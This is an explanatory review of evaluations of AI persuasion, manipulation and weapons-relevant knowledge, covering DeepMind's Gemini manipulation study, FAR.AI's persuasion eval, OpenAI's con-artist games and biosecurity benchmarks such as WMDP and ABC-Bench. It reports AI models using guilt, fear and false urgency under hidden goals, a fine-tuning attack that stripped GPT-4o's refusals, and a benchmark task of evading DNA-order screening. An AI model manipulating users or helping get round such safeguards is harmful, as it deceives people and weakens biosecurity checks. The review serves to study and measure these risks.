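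| Subject | Told to manipulate? | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief | Petition or advice | Money |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Public policy | Yes | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Public policy | No | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | Yes | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
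| Finance | No | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | Yes | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| Health | No | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

On public policy and finance, both models changed beliefs more than the cards did. The effects on what people did with their money were smaller and clear only in finance, where about 61 per cent of people who talked to a model invested their bonus, compared with 52 per cent of the card group. This is weak evidence of harm, because the measure, as the paper describes it, counts anyone who invested, including people who ignored the model's advice. The £1 bonus could also double, stay the same or halve, so investing it would return £1.17 on average if the three outcomes were equally likely.

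Health had the weakest results. When the model wasn't instructed to manipulate, it did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions when discussing health. Participants rated its knowledge of health at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for finance and 4.3 for public policy.

But the cards also worked much better in health, where the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. They strengthened the beliefs of 58 per cent of the people whose beliefs had room to strengthen, compared with 47 per cent on public policy and only 17 per cent in finance. The model with instructions to manipulate did so for 59 per cent in health, 56 per cent on public policy and 49 per cent in finance. By this measure it did best in health and worst in finance, the reverse of the ranking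 by odds ratio. The study lacked a group that saw no arguments, which would have shown how much people's beliefs change anyway, so it's hard to know whether Gemini is a poor manipulator on health or was just compared with more persuasive cards.

### Manipulative tactics and whether they worked

To measure process harm, the researchers counted how often Gemini used any of eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, casting doubt on people or institutions around the participant, casting doubt on the participant's perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. On public policy, Gemini used at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of responses when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it was not.

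People are more likely to encounter a tactic over a whole conversation than in a single response. If the tactics were spread at random, at least one would appear in about 84 per cent of five-response conversations with the instruction and 37 per cent without it. The real shares are probably lower, since a model that has used a tactic once may be more likely to use it again in the same conversation.

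Another language model, acting as judge, did the counting. It agreed with outside experts on 95 per cent of clear-cut examples, but with lay raters on only 57 per cent of a harder set. When experts reviewed a few of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with the lay raters was slightly below zero. The gap between 30.3 and 8.8 per cent is more trustworthy than either figure because the same judge produced both.

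The model with the 8.8 per cent rate still had a hidden goal, so that figure isn't the rate in everyday use. Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk to simulated participants. The judge found manipulative tactics in 1.9 per cent of responses when Gemini only had to help the participant decide. With a hidden goal, the rate was 22.3 per cent without the instruction to manipulate and 64.5 per cent with it. Both hidden-goal rates are more than twice those with real people, which the researchers attribute to differences in how real and simulated participants behave.

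The model instructed to manipulate used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other model, but had about the same effect on policy views. It flipped 49 per cent of opponents, compared with 46 per cent for the other model, and strengthened the beliefs of 56 per cent, compared with 55. Allowing for chance, its true advantage in flipping opponents could be anywhere from about −3 to +10 points. A very large benefit from manipulation is therefore unlikely, but a gain of 5 points is still possible and would matter to a campaign.

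Instructing the model to manipulate made a significant difference in three of the four comparisons of beliefs in finance and health. For example, it raised the share of flipped preferences in health from 41 to 55 per cent. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the judge, so it is unclear whether tactics caused these gains. Health participants also found the model more knowledgeable and helpful when it had this instruction, so it may simply have been a better conversation partner.

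People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are correlations, and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. Appeals to fear may put people off, or Gemini may have used such appeals when someone was already resisting.

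A single manipulation score would leave out much of this. The instruction to manipulate would seem to make Gemini more than three times as dangerous if a developer reported only how often tactics appeared, but hardly any more dangerous if it reported only the effect on policy views. An average of the two would have no clear meaning. A useful report would give both figures for each subject, along with the comparison group's results.

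Results also varied between countries. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed significantly from each other in 5 of 12. On public policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign up for something or give money.

Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that findings from one country may not apply in another, but the evidence for this is less direct than it looks. The comparisons between countries appear to pool people who talked to Gemini with people who read cards, so they show that populations respond differently to one-sided material, not that AI adds more in one country than in another. The policies also differed, with Indian participants discussing subjects such as farm subsidies and British participants discussing subjects such as tax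 on private schools.

### Ethical limits

Ethics committees would not let researchers trick people out of their savings or talk them out of cancer treatment, so the campaign groups, funds and supplements in the DeepMind study were all fictitious. Participants couldn't leave the browser window to look them up, and afterwards they had to watch a video explaining the truth and pass a quiz on it. They could lose at most a bonus of a few pounds. The model argued for the steady fund with some people and the risky fund with others, so many of its successes would not have harmed anyone even if the funds had been real.

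It is hard to know whether these substitutes make manipulation look easier or harder than it is. People may readily change their minds about a supplement they first heard of five minutes ago, and may guard their savings more carefully than a £1 bonus. But a romance fraudster can work on one lonely person for weeks. The DeepMind study used only text and did not cover romance, companionship or mental health. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that included emotional decisions, such as how to resolve a conflict, but had only 233 participants.

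*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary of the research, says the company is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs and plans to study audio, video and images. DeepMind has also added an exploratory threshold for manipulation to its safety framework. King cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it, so King's description of the study as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world" is too strong.

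### Attempts to persuade on harmful topics

Some topics, such as joining a terrorist group, are too dangerous to try on volunteers even with fictitious stakes. For these, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI uses a simulated listener. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) measures how often a model tries to persuade the listener and does not measure whether the argument works. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines an attempt as anything a model writes that appears meant to influence what someone believes or intends to do.

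The tested model receives a statement and an instruction to persuade a user that the statement is right. GPT-4o plays the user, who objects to the statement and whose belief in it starts at 0 to 20 out of 100. The conversation usually lasts three rounds. After each round, GPT-4o also judges whether the tested model's reply attempted to persuade the user, and a smaller model checks whether the reply was a refusal. The main results use the first reply.

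The 600 statements are divided evenly into six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts such as torture and mass murder. The researchers generated the plainly harmful statements with a model they had trained not to refuse, because many ordinary models would not write them.

The judge in the DeepMind study checks for illegitimate methods, whatever the goal. APE counts any argument for the assigned statement, even an honest one, so whether an attempt is harmful depends on the statement. A calm, truthful case for a controversial policy would therefore count as an attempt in APE but not as manipulation in the DeepMind study.

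In the 2025 tests, every model argued for harmless statements when told to, and most also argued for conspiracy theories. GPT-4o tried to persuade in 59 out of 100 cases involving plainly harmful statements, but it refused every time the researchers asked it to help carry out the acts in those statements. Its developer had evidently trained it to recognise requests for help with violence, but not requests to talk someone else into it.

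These rates are reasonably robust to the choice of judge and simulated user. Across five judges and two simulated users, GPT-4o's rate on the harmful statements ranged from 56 to 74 per cent. Human raters agreed with the standard judge on 84 per cent of replies in a sample that included many difficult cases and no outright refusals. But the judge could not reliably grade how hard a model was trying. When the researchers told GPT-4o to argue at one of 100 levels of intensity, the judge identified the level only 2 per cent of the time. APE therefore records only whether a model tried to persuade, and it counts a weak argument for violence the same as a strong one.

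*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in February 2026. The table shows how often models attempted persuasion on the plainly harmful statements.

| Developer | Earlier model | Model tested in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 59% | GPT-5.1: near 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: about 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: near 0% |
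| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 35% | Gemini 3 Pro: about 90% with low reasoning, about 25% with high reasoning |

The improvement looks larger or smaller depending on the earlier model used for comparison. OpenAI's o3 already refused almost all of the harmful requests in the 2025 tests. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 also began to refuse 15 to 20 per cent of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or against human control of AI.

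Kowal and colleagues conclude that Gemini got worse, but in their own figures this depends on the reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. With high reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade less often than the 35 per cent reported for its predecessor. The setting made no difference for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. The wording of the instructions mattered less. The standard prompt describes the conversation as a research study and tells the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade in 75 per cent of cases.

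Google's earlier releases were just as inconsistent. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro from May 2025 argued for most of the harmful statements. After the researchers told Google, the attempt rate in the next version was about 50 percentage points lower on two of the five groups of harmful topics. This suggests that attempt rates depend mainly on each round of safety training, not on how capable the model is, and that a good result for one version is a poor predictor of the result for the next. The February results do not cover the models these companies have released since, but anyone can test those models with the version of *APE* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, by supplying only the model's name.

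A low score is also weak evidence of how a model will behave once someone has altered it. Kowal and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove GPT-4o's refusals, and the model's attempt rate rose to between 93 and 100 per cent on every group of harmful topics. In a small course project, Begmuratov (2026) found that four unaltered open models argued for conspiracy theories on 85 to 100 per cent of 100 statements.

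A model that is willing to manipulate people may not succeed, and measuring success takes large samples. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model used manipulative tactics more often than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimated odds of a flipped belief had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the error bars were too wide to establish a difference. They consider a real increase the most likely explanation, and the estimate does favor an increase over no change, but only weakly.

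## Automated persuasion tests and their disagreement

Simulating the listener, as FAR.AI does, avoids endangering volunteers and also makes it easier to test every new model. A developer that releases several models a year can't easily recruit 10,000 people to test each one, so researchers often use a second model to play the person being persuaded (the persuadee). They can run a thousand conversations with every new version and keep the persuadee the same each time. Most of these tests measure whether the persuasion succeeds, so their results depend much more than FAR.AI's on how realistically the second model reacts.

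### Two games from OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* (2025) describes MakeMePay, a test in which one model plays a con artist and another plays the mark. OpenAI tells the con artist to manipulate someone who has just received money into making a payment. It tells the mark that it has been awarded $100 and should be rational about how to use it. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations per model, always with GPT-4o as the mark, and reported how often the mark paid anything and how much of the available $100,000 it gave away.

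Different models came first on these two measures. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment most often, in 57 per cent of conversations, partly by asking for as little as $2 or $3. Deep research, a model built to research questions on the web but tested without web access, took the most money, 21 per cent of the total. The amount taken would presumably matter more to a real fraudster than how often people paid.

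MakeMeSay gives the manipulator a secret codeword, such as "combat" or "crate", and it has to get the other model to say the word without arousing suspicion or saying it first. The other model learns about the game only at the end, when it has to guess the codeword. If it guesses correctly, the manipulator loses. GPT-4.5 won 72 per cent of games against GPT-4o. Deep research had taken the most money in MakeMePay, but it won only 24 per cent of games in MakeMeSay, fewer than GPT-4o won as manipulator.

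It is unclear what real harm MakeMeSay represents. Steering a conversation towards a word is a little like coaxing a password out of someone, except that people have no reason to guard an ordinary word such as "crate". OpenAI said in the same document that it was reconsidering how it assessed persuasion, because real influence also depends on how content is personalised, distributed and repeated over time.

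A MakeMePay score also depends on the mark's instructions. In Inspect's *Make Me Pay*, a public version of the game, the default mark is told to be cautious but not suspicious. A "guarded" mark is told to expect deception and not to give money away for any reason, while a "generous" one is told to want to give it away as soon as possible. The same con-artist model could look harmless or very dangerous depending on this setting. The public version runs only 20 conversations by default. If about half of them end in a payment, the margin of error is roughly 22 percentage points either way, compared with 3 points for OpenAI's 1,000 conversations.

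### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

If these games and other automated tests measured a single ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) checked this by adapting nine published tests to one set-up and running them on the same 15 models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-4.1 mini played every simulated persuadee, and GPT-4o was the judge in tests that needed one.

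| Test | The model's task | Type | Reliability | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about politics or society | Rational | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one debate argument over another | Rational | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Rational | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Rational | 0.99 | 0.58 |
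| MakeMeSay | Get someone to say a codeword unawares | Manipulative | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant person into a harmless request | Rational | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con someone into giving money | Manipulative | 0.97 | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince someone of a false fact | Manipulative | 0.98 | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a three-way debate | Manipulative | 0.74 | not calculated |

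The tests use different units, such as dollars, win rates and changes of opinion, so the researchers compared rankings instead of scores. A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. When there are no ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings and *n* is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If two rankings of 15 models differ only because first and second place have swapped, the correlation is 0.996.

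Across the eight most reliable tests, the mean correlation between pairs of tests was 0.25. With 15 models, a model's rank therefore typically differs by about five places between two tests, compared with about six if the rankings were random. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

The researchers tested only fifteen models, and their interval for the mean correlation runs from 0 to 0.50. The true agreement could be moderate, but it is very unlikely to be strong. Most of the agreement came from weaker models, which usually ranked near the bottom. The mean correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers and 0.00 among the other five, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. The tests might agree better on a different five, but these are the kind of models that developers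 most need to test.

### Why noise is not the explanation

Two tests of the same ability can disagree by chance if each contains too few items. To check for this, Dementaviciute and colleagues repeatedly split each test's items into two random halves and measured how well the halves' results agreed. The resulting measure, called reliability, is 1 when chance plays no part. Eight tests had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99.

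Noise lowers the correlation between two tests, and a standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without it:

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{r_a r_b}}$$

Here *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the reliabilities of the two tests. If both were 0.8, the correction would raise a correlation of 0.25 to 0.25 / 0.8, or about 0.31, still far below the 0.7 that the researchers use as a reference for two measures of the same property. For noise alone to reduce a true correlation of 0.7 to 0.25, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.36. With the measured reliabilities, the corrected mean correlation was 0.29.

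A reliable test can still be biased. If a judge always prefers longer answers, both halves of the test will favour the same long-winded models. Small choices in the set-up can also change a ranking consistently. Mislead Debate, the one unreliable test, limited each message to 512 tokens (a few hundred words). When the researchers removed the limit, its reliability rose to 0.93, but the new ranking correlated only 0.21 with the old one. Reduce Meat uses two simulated people, one easier to persuade than the other, and the model rankings from the two had a correlation of −0.30. Each of those rankings is based on only 40 conversations per model, so the negative sign may be due to chance, but the rankings clearly differ.

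### What a refusal should score

Some of the disagreement arises because models refuse some tasks and not others. Five of the seven academic papers behind these tests don't mention refusals, although the way a test counts them can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A refuses 80 of 100 requests to con someone and succeeds in 18 of the other 20, while model B never refuses and succeeds in 40 of the 100. Model A scores 18 per cent if the test counts refusals as failures and 90 per cent if it excludes them, while B scores 40 per cent either way.

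Counting refusals as zero measures how much successful persuasion a user would get from the deployed model by simply asking, while excluding them measures how persuasive the model is when it complies. The second figure is more relevant to someone who can remove the refusals, as FAR.AI's researchers did with GPT-4o. But it is still an imperfect measure of ability, because a model may comply only with the milder or more plausible requests, which are probably easier to succeed at.

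Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refusals and empty replies as zero in their main results. Excluding them raised the mean correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of the increase came from dropping Claude Fable 5.1's score on MakeMeSay, where it refused every game. Nearly all the rest came from MakeMePay, which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, almost always refused to play.

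OpenAI did not report MakeMeSay results for versions of its models without safety measures, because the models did not refuse the task. That was reasonable in 2025. But if a model always refuses, the game measures only willingness, and a developer that wants to measure ability has to test a version from before the final safety training.

Models can also refuse indirectly, which is harder to detect. In False Claim, the model has to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64 per cent of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Refusal rates, counting both kinds, ranged from 12 to 84 per cent across models, and the models that refused most had the lowest scores. When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the claim, GPT-5.6 Sol moved from among the least effective models to among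 the most effective, succeeding 91 per cent of the time compared with a median of 63 per cent. The test's average correlation with the other reliable tests also rose, from −0.26 to 0.38.

### Task type and general capability

The five tests of rational persuasion correlated moderately with one another (mean 0.56). The three reliable tests of manipulative persuasion had almost no correlation with one another (0.03) or with the rational tests (0.06). Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two models on four of the five rational tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulative ones.

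This is weak evidence that persuasion and manipulation are separate abilities. The researchers tried 18 ways of grouping eight tests, so at least one grouping was likely to show a large gap by chance. The probability of seeing such a large gap by chance was 0.036 before they corrected for this and 0.39 afterwards. The gap also shrank by about two thirds when they excluded refusals, and by a similar amount when they adjusted for general capability. Much of the gap may therefore be due to which models are more capable and which tasks they refuse.

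The researchers measured general capability by averaging each model's results on a knowledge and reasoning test and an instruction-following test. Subjective Opinion ranked the models in almost the same order as this average, with a correlation of 0.90. False Claim ranked them partly in reverse, because the more capable models declined more often. Adjusting for capability lowered the mean correlation between the persuasion tests from 0.25 to 0.15. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to about zero, so their agreement seems to have mostly reflected general capability.

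Whether that is a flaw depends on the test's purpose. Persuading someone takes knowledge and the ability to follow a conversation, so a good test should track capability to some extent, and adjusting for capability may remove part of what the test should measure. But a developer that already has general benchmark results learns little from a persuasion test that ranks models in the same order.

The researchers adapted every test to the common set-up and did not rerun any in its full original form, so the results apply only to the adapted versions. The shared persuadee and judge should make the tests agree more, so the originals may disagree even more than these versions do. But a weak persuadee could make the tests agree less. If every strong model persuades GPT-4.1 mini, a test can't distinguish between those models.

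### Do simulated persuadees behave like people?

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5, as well as before and after the conversation. About half barely changed their opinion. The others typically shifted a lot early on and then drifted partway back.

The researchers then tested simulated persuadees with a persuader that only repeated, at every turn, that the proposition was true or false. When an ordinary chat model played the persuadee, this repetition moved it about 8 points further on a 100-point scale than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, repetition raised the persuadee's support from 3 to 92, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 3. On some issues, this kind of persuadee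 was also easier to move in one direction than the other.

As an alternative, the researchers built a persuadee around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs that each have a probability. A language model splits each message into separate claims, the program adjusts the relevant probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits them. Repetition shifted this persuadee's beliefs less than GPT-5's messages did.

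The choice of persuadee changed which persuader appeared best. The researchers compared five frontier models and the repeating program. The program ranked second against the ordinary chat model but last against the Bayesian persuadee. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did substantially worse against the Bayesian persuadee than against the chat model.

This shows that simulators can disagree, but not that the Bayesian one is right. A language model scored the Bayesian simulator's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and about 65 for the ordinary model's. But when Moore and colleagues compared the Bayesian simulator's final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar positions, it was hardly more accurate than the ordinary model. They also did not test the six persuaders on people, so nobody knows which ranking people would have produced.

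Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a second persuadee, a Claude model, and the rankings stayed fairly similar, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. But both persuadees were ordinary chat models and may be unrealistic in the same ways.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran MakeMePay with people as the targets. Among the 34 people who had not been trained in how language models work, 11 (32.4 per cent) agreed to pay. The researchers compare this with OpenAI's 57 per cent and suggest that tests between two models may overstate how susceptible people are.

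The comparison does not support that conclusion well, because the con artist was GPT-4o in this study and GPT-4.5 in the OpenAI test that produced the 57 per cent figure, where GPT-4o was the mark. The small sample does not explain the gap, since with 34 people the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 49 per cent, which is still below 57. Schmalbach, a software developer, reports on his blog that GPT-4o obtained a payment in 1 per cent of OpenAI's games. If that second-hand figure is right, GPT-4o did far better against people than against a model, and the automated test understated human susceptibility.

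The result also looks different when measured by the amount paid rather than the number of payments. The people who agreed to pay offered $60.82 on average, so the group as a whole gave up about $20 of every $100, nearly the same share as deep research took from GPT-4o. But Fan and colleagues had told participants that the money was imaginary, which probably made them more generous.

Testing the same models on both people and simulated persuadees and comparing the two rankings would give better evidence. Existing checks of this kind cover only some automated tests. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, automated tests agree well with human judgements when they score the quality of written arguments, but results are mixed when they try to measure a change in belief or behaviour.

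## Written and computer-based tests of weapons-relevant knowledge

Researchers can check an automated persuasion test by repeating it with people, but they can't check a weapons test by having people build a weapon with a model's help, because that would be a crime and might kill someone. Publishing the exact questions an attacker needs answered would also spread dangerous information. Evaluators therefore use proxies, which are tasks that draw on similar knowledge or skill but are safe enough to give to a model.

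### Multiple-choice knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used proxy, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). It has 4,157 four-option questions, of which 1,520 are on biology, 412 on chemistry and the rest on cybersecurity. Academics and consultants worked out how an attack might proceed, then wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, borders on it or forms part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

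The experts judged 122 biology questions too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues kept these private and used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy. Two small open models were about as accurate on the private questions as on the public ones, which suggests that removing the sensitive questions did not make the test much easier. But the same project produced both sets in the same format, so the comparison doesn't show that a model with a high score could help someone build a weapon.

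When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 answered 81.6 per cent of the biology questions and 59.7 per cent of the chemistry questions correctly. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The results included no human scores for comparison. GPT-4's biology score was already three quarters of the way from guessing to a perfect score, which left little room to measure improvement in later models.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They suggest treating a high score as a reason for closer examination, for example by biosecurity experts.

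A low score is less reassuring if a developer publishes the model's weights, because others may be able to restore the missing knowledge through further training. Li and colleagues also designed WMDP to test unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. Their method cut one model's biology score from 76.3 to 30.9 per cent, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 72.9 to 69.0. But when they removed another model's knowledge of cybersecurity and then trained it further on cybersecurity texts, its score recovered.

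### Troubleshooting questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is meant to measure knowledge that laboratory workers often need but may not find in a textbook, such as why an experiment has failed. Its questions present problems with virology experiments, often with an image, and the answers are meant to be impossible to find online, according to Ho and Berg's review for the research institute Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025).

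Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1 per cent on average, even though they answered only questions in their own specialities. The best model at launch in 2025 scored 43.8 per cent, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Specialists who fail nearly four in five of these questions presumably still get their own experiments to work, so the test must depend heavily on knowledge that everyday work doesn't require, or on very strict marking. The model's higher score therefore doesn't make it twice as good as a virologist.

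Two websites that track benchmarks give later scores. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists 48 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, and LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* lists 61 per cent for Grok 4.1 Thinking. The gap is weak evidence that Grok knows more virology, because the two scores may come from different versions of the test. TakeOverBench describes questions that often include images, whereas LLM Stats classes the benchmark as text. Both models scored far higher than the virologists but well short of a perfect score. Developers have since tested newer models. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has results for both a VCT and a separate "Biosecurity VCT".

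ProtocolQA, another troubleshooting test, is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tasks that the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024. Models answer multiple-choice questions about what is wrong in published laboratory protocols that were altered to contain errors. Ho and Berg object that errors planted on purpose may not resemble the ones that happen in a laboratory, and that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

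By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered LAB-Bench largely saturated. On most of the public biology tests they examined, including ProtocolQA, models had gone from scoring mostly below human experts in early 2023 to scoring clearly above them.

Later, however, OpenAI reportedly found that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8 per cent on ProtocolQA, compared with 54 per cent for experts. (The best VCT score at launch was also 43.8 per cent, but the two tests have different questions and human baselines.) A newer model is unlikely to score so low on a saturated test, so the figure probably comes from an open-ended version, in which the model has to write its own answer. xAI also lists an open-ended version. If so, much of the earlier success may have depended on having answers to choose from, which an attacker trying to fix a failed experiment would not have.

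Other test designers have made similar changes. *K-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test built from scientists' real requests, describes two examples. LABBench2 revises LAB-Bench with written answers and more realistic settings, and BenchBench-Protocol uses changes that scientists actually made to published protocols. Using real changes addresses the objection to planted errors, but these tests cover everyday biology, so they still don't show how much a model knows about dangerous work.

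### Agents that use biological software

A model that can run programs and search the web can do part of a task itself instead of answering questions about it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a command line and biology software and set them three tasks: designing DNA fragments that can be joined, evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and writing code for a liquid-handling laboratory robot. A program marked the results against fixed criteria and gave partial credit. Each model attempted every task ten times.

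For comparison, the researchers recruited biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent experience and had programmed in Python for at least two years. The biologists had up to five hours per task, could not use AI and received $200 for each task they finished.

| Task | Experts' mean score | Models' scores | Models that refused every time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Designing DNA fragments | 0.33 (12 people) | 0.70–1.00 | 0 of 8 |
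| Evading checks on DNA orders | 0.22 (13 people) | 0.39–0.78 | 3 of 8 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.20 (9 people) | 0.51–1.00 | 0 of 8 |

Liu and colleagues report that, excluding refusals, every tested model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. On the fragment task, this only required scoring above roughly zero. The published averages and percentiles imply that one of the 12 experts scored 1.00, four scored about 0.75, and seven scored zero or very close to it. The five experts who got the task to work did about as well as the models.

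The format probably explains many of the failures. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that biologists normally design fragments by hand or with a dedicated program, not by writing code, and that several people made programming errors. The comparison shows that models are better than most of these biologists at turning biology problems into working code, but it is weaker evidence that the models understand the biology better.

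The researchers also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, with OpenAI's o4-mini-high writing the code and a harmless commercial kit supplying the materials. A human assistant described the set-up to the model and passed back any error messages until the code ran. All three attempts produced the intended DNA, though with so few attempts the true success rate could be as low as about 37 per cent. The model did better here than in the simulation, where it didn't always check its own work, so an automated test can underestimate what a model achieves when a person reports errors to it.

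Refusals make the screening task hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised the task's purpose and refused every time, even though the researchers had worded the instructions to hide it. The scores exclude refused attempts, so the benchmark doesn't measure what these three models could do if someone removed their safety training. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on the fragment task comes from fewer than half of its attempts, because it refused the rest.

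Refusal has to be tested separately. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) does this with 542 biology prompts. A model open to the general public should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144, which are harmless but sometimes close to a dangerous subject. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score while being useless to biologists.

### Saturation

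A test can rule out a danger only if a dangerous model would pass and a safe one would fail. Once every new model passes, the test no longer helps evaluators tell the two apart. A saturated test also hides improvement, because if one model scores 97 per cent, its successor can score at most 3 points higher, however much more capable it is.

Two models with nearly perfect WMDP scores might differ greatly in how much they could help a novice, so such scores don't mean that models have become as dangerous as they can be. Ho and Berg conclude that existing tests do not give strong evidence that models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But they think Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because the tests could not rule out the danger either.

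Harder tests have not left models much room to improve either. The best model already outscored the virologists on the VCT when that test came out. At least one model had a perfect score on two of the three ABC-Bench tasks by the time the paper appeared. Companies had been using those tasks since 2025, so this partly reflects slow publication. Even so, anyone who waits for published benchmarks will often get a test that is nearly too easy for current models.

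Tests with open-ended answers are useful for a while, but someone has to mark the answers, and a model used for marking can make mistakes. Tests of whole projects would probably stay useful longer, since a project can fail at many points, but they would be harder to make safe.

### Covering every step on a path to harm

Liu and colleagues argue that tests are especially informative when each one corresponds to a step on a path to harm. The chances of completing each step multiply, so helping with the weakest step can matter more than perfecting all the others. Suppose a plan has three steps at a computer, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, and one in a laboratory with a 5 per cent chance. The whole plan succeeds 3.6 per cent of the time. A model that made all three computer steps certain to succeed would raise this to only 5 per cent, while one that doubled the chance of success in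 the laboratory would raise it to 7.3 per cent. Tests of only the computer steps would show a large improvement from the first model and none from the second.

Multiplying benchmark scores in the same way would be misleading, because they measure how many criteria an answer meets, not how often a whole step works. On ABC-Bench, the three scores of the best all-round model multiply to 0.73 and the experts' averages to 0.015, which would make the model seem 50 times as likely to succeed. The experts' averages are also the wrong comparison, because an organised group would give each step to its best person. And the three tasks cover only part of the path, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

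Safety rules make some of the gaps unavoidable. Li and colleagues based WMDP on the steps from the idea for an attack to the release of a pathogen, but deliberately limited the material on release because the questions themselves could have been dangerous. Private tests can cover such steps, but outsiders can't judge how good those tests are.

The limiting step can also change. Li and colleagues point out that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment and materials less of an obstacle, in which case knowledge would matter more. Knowledge tests that seem to measure the easy part today could then become more relevant.

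### Chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons

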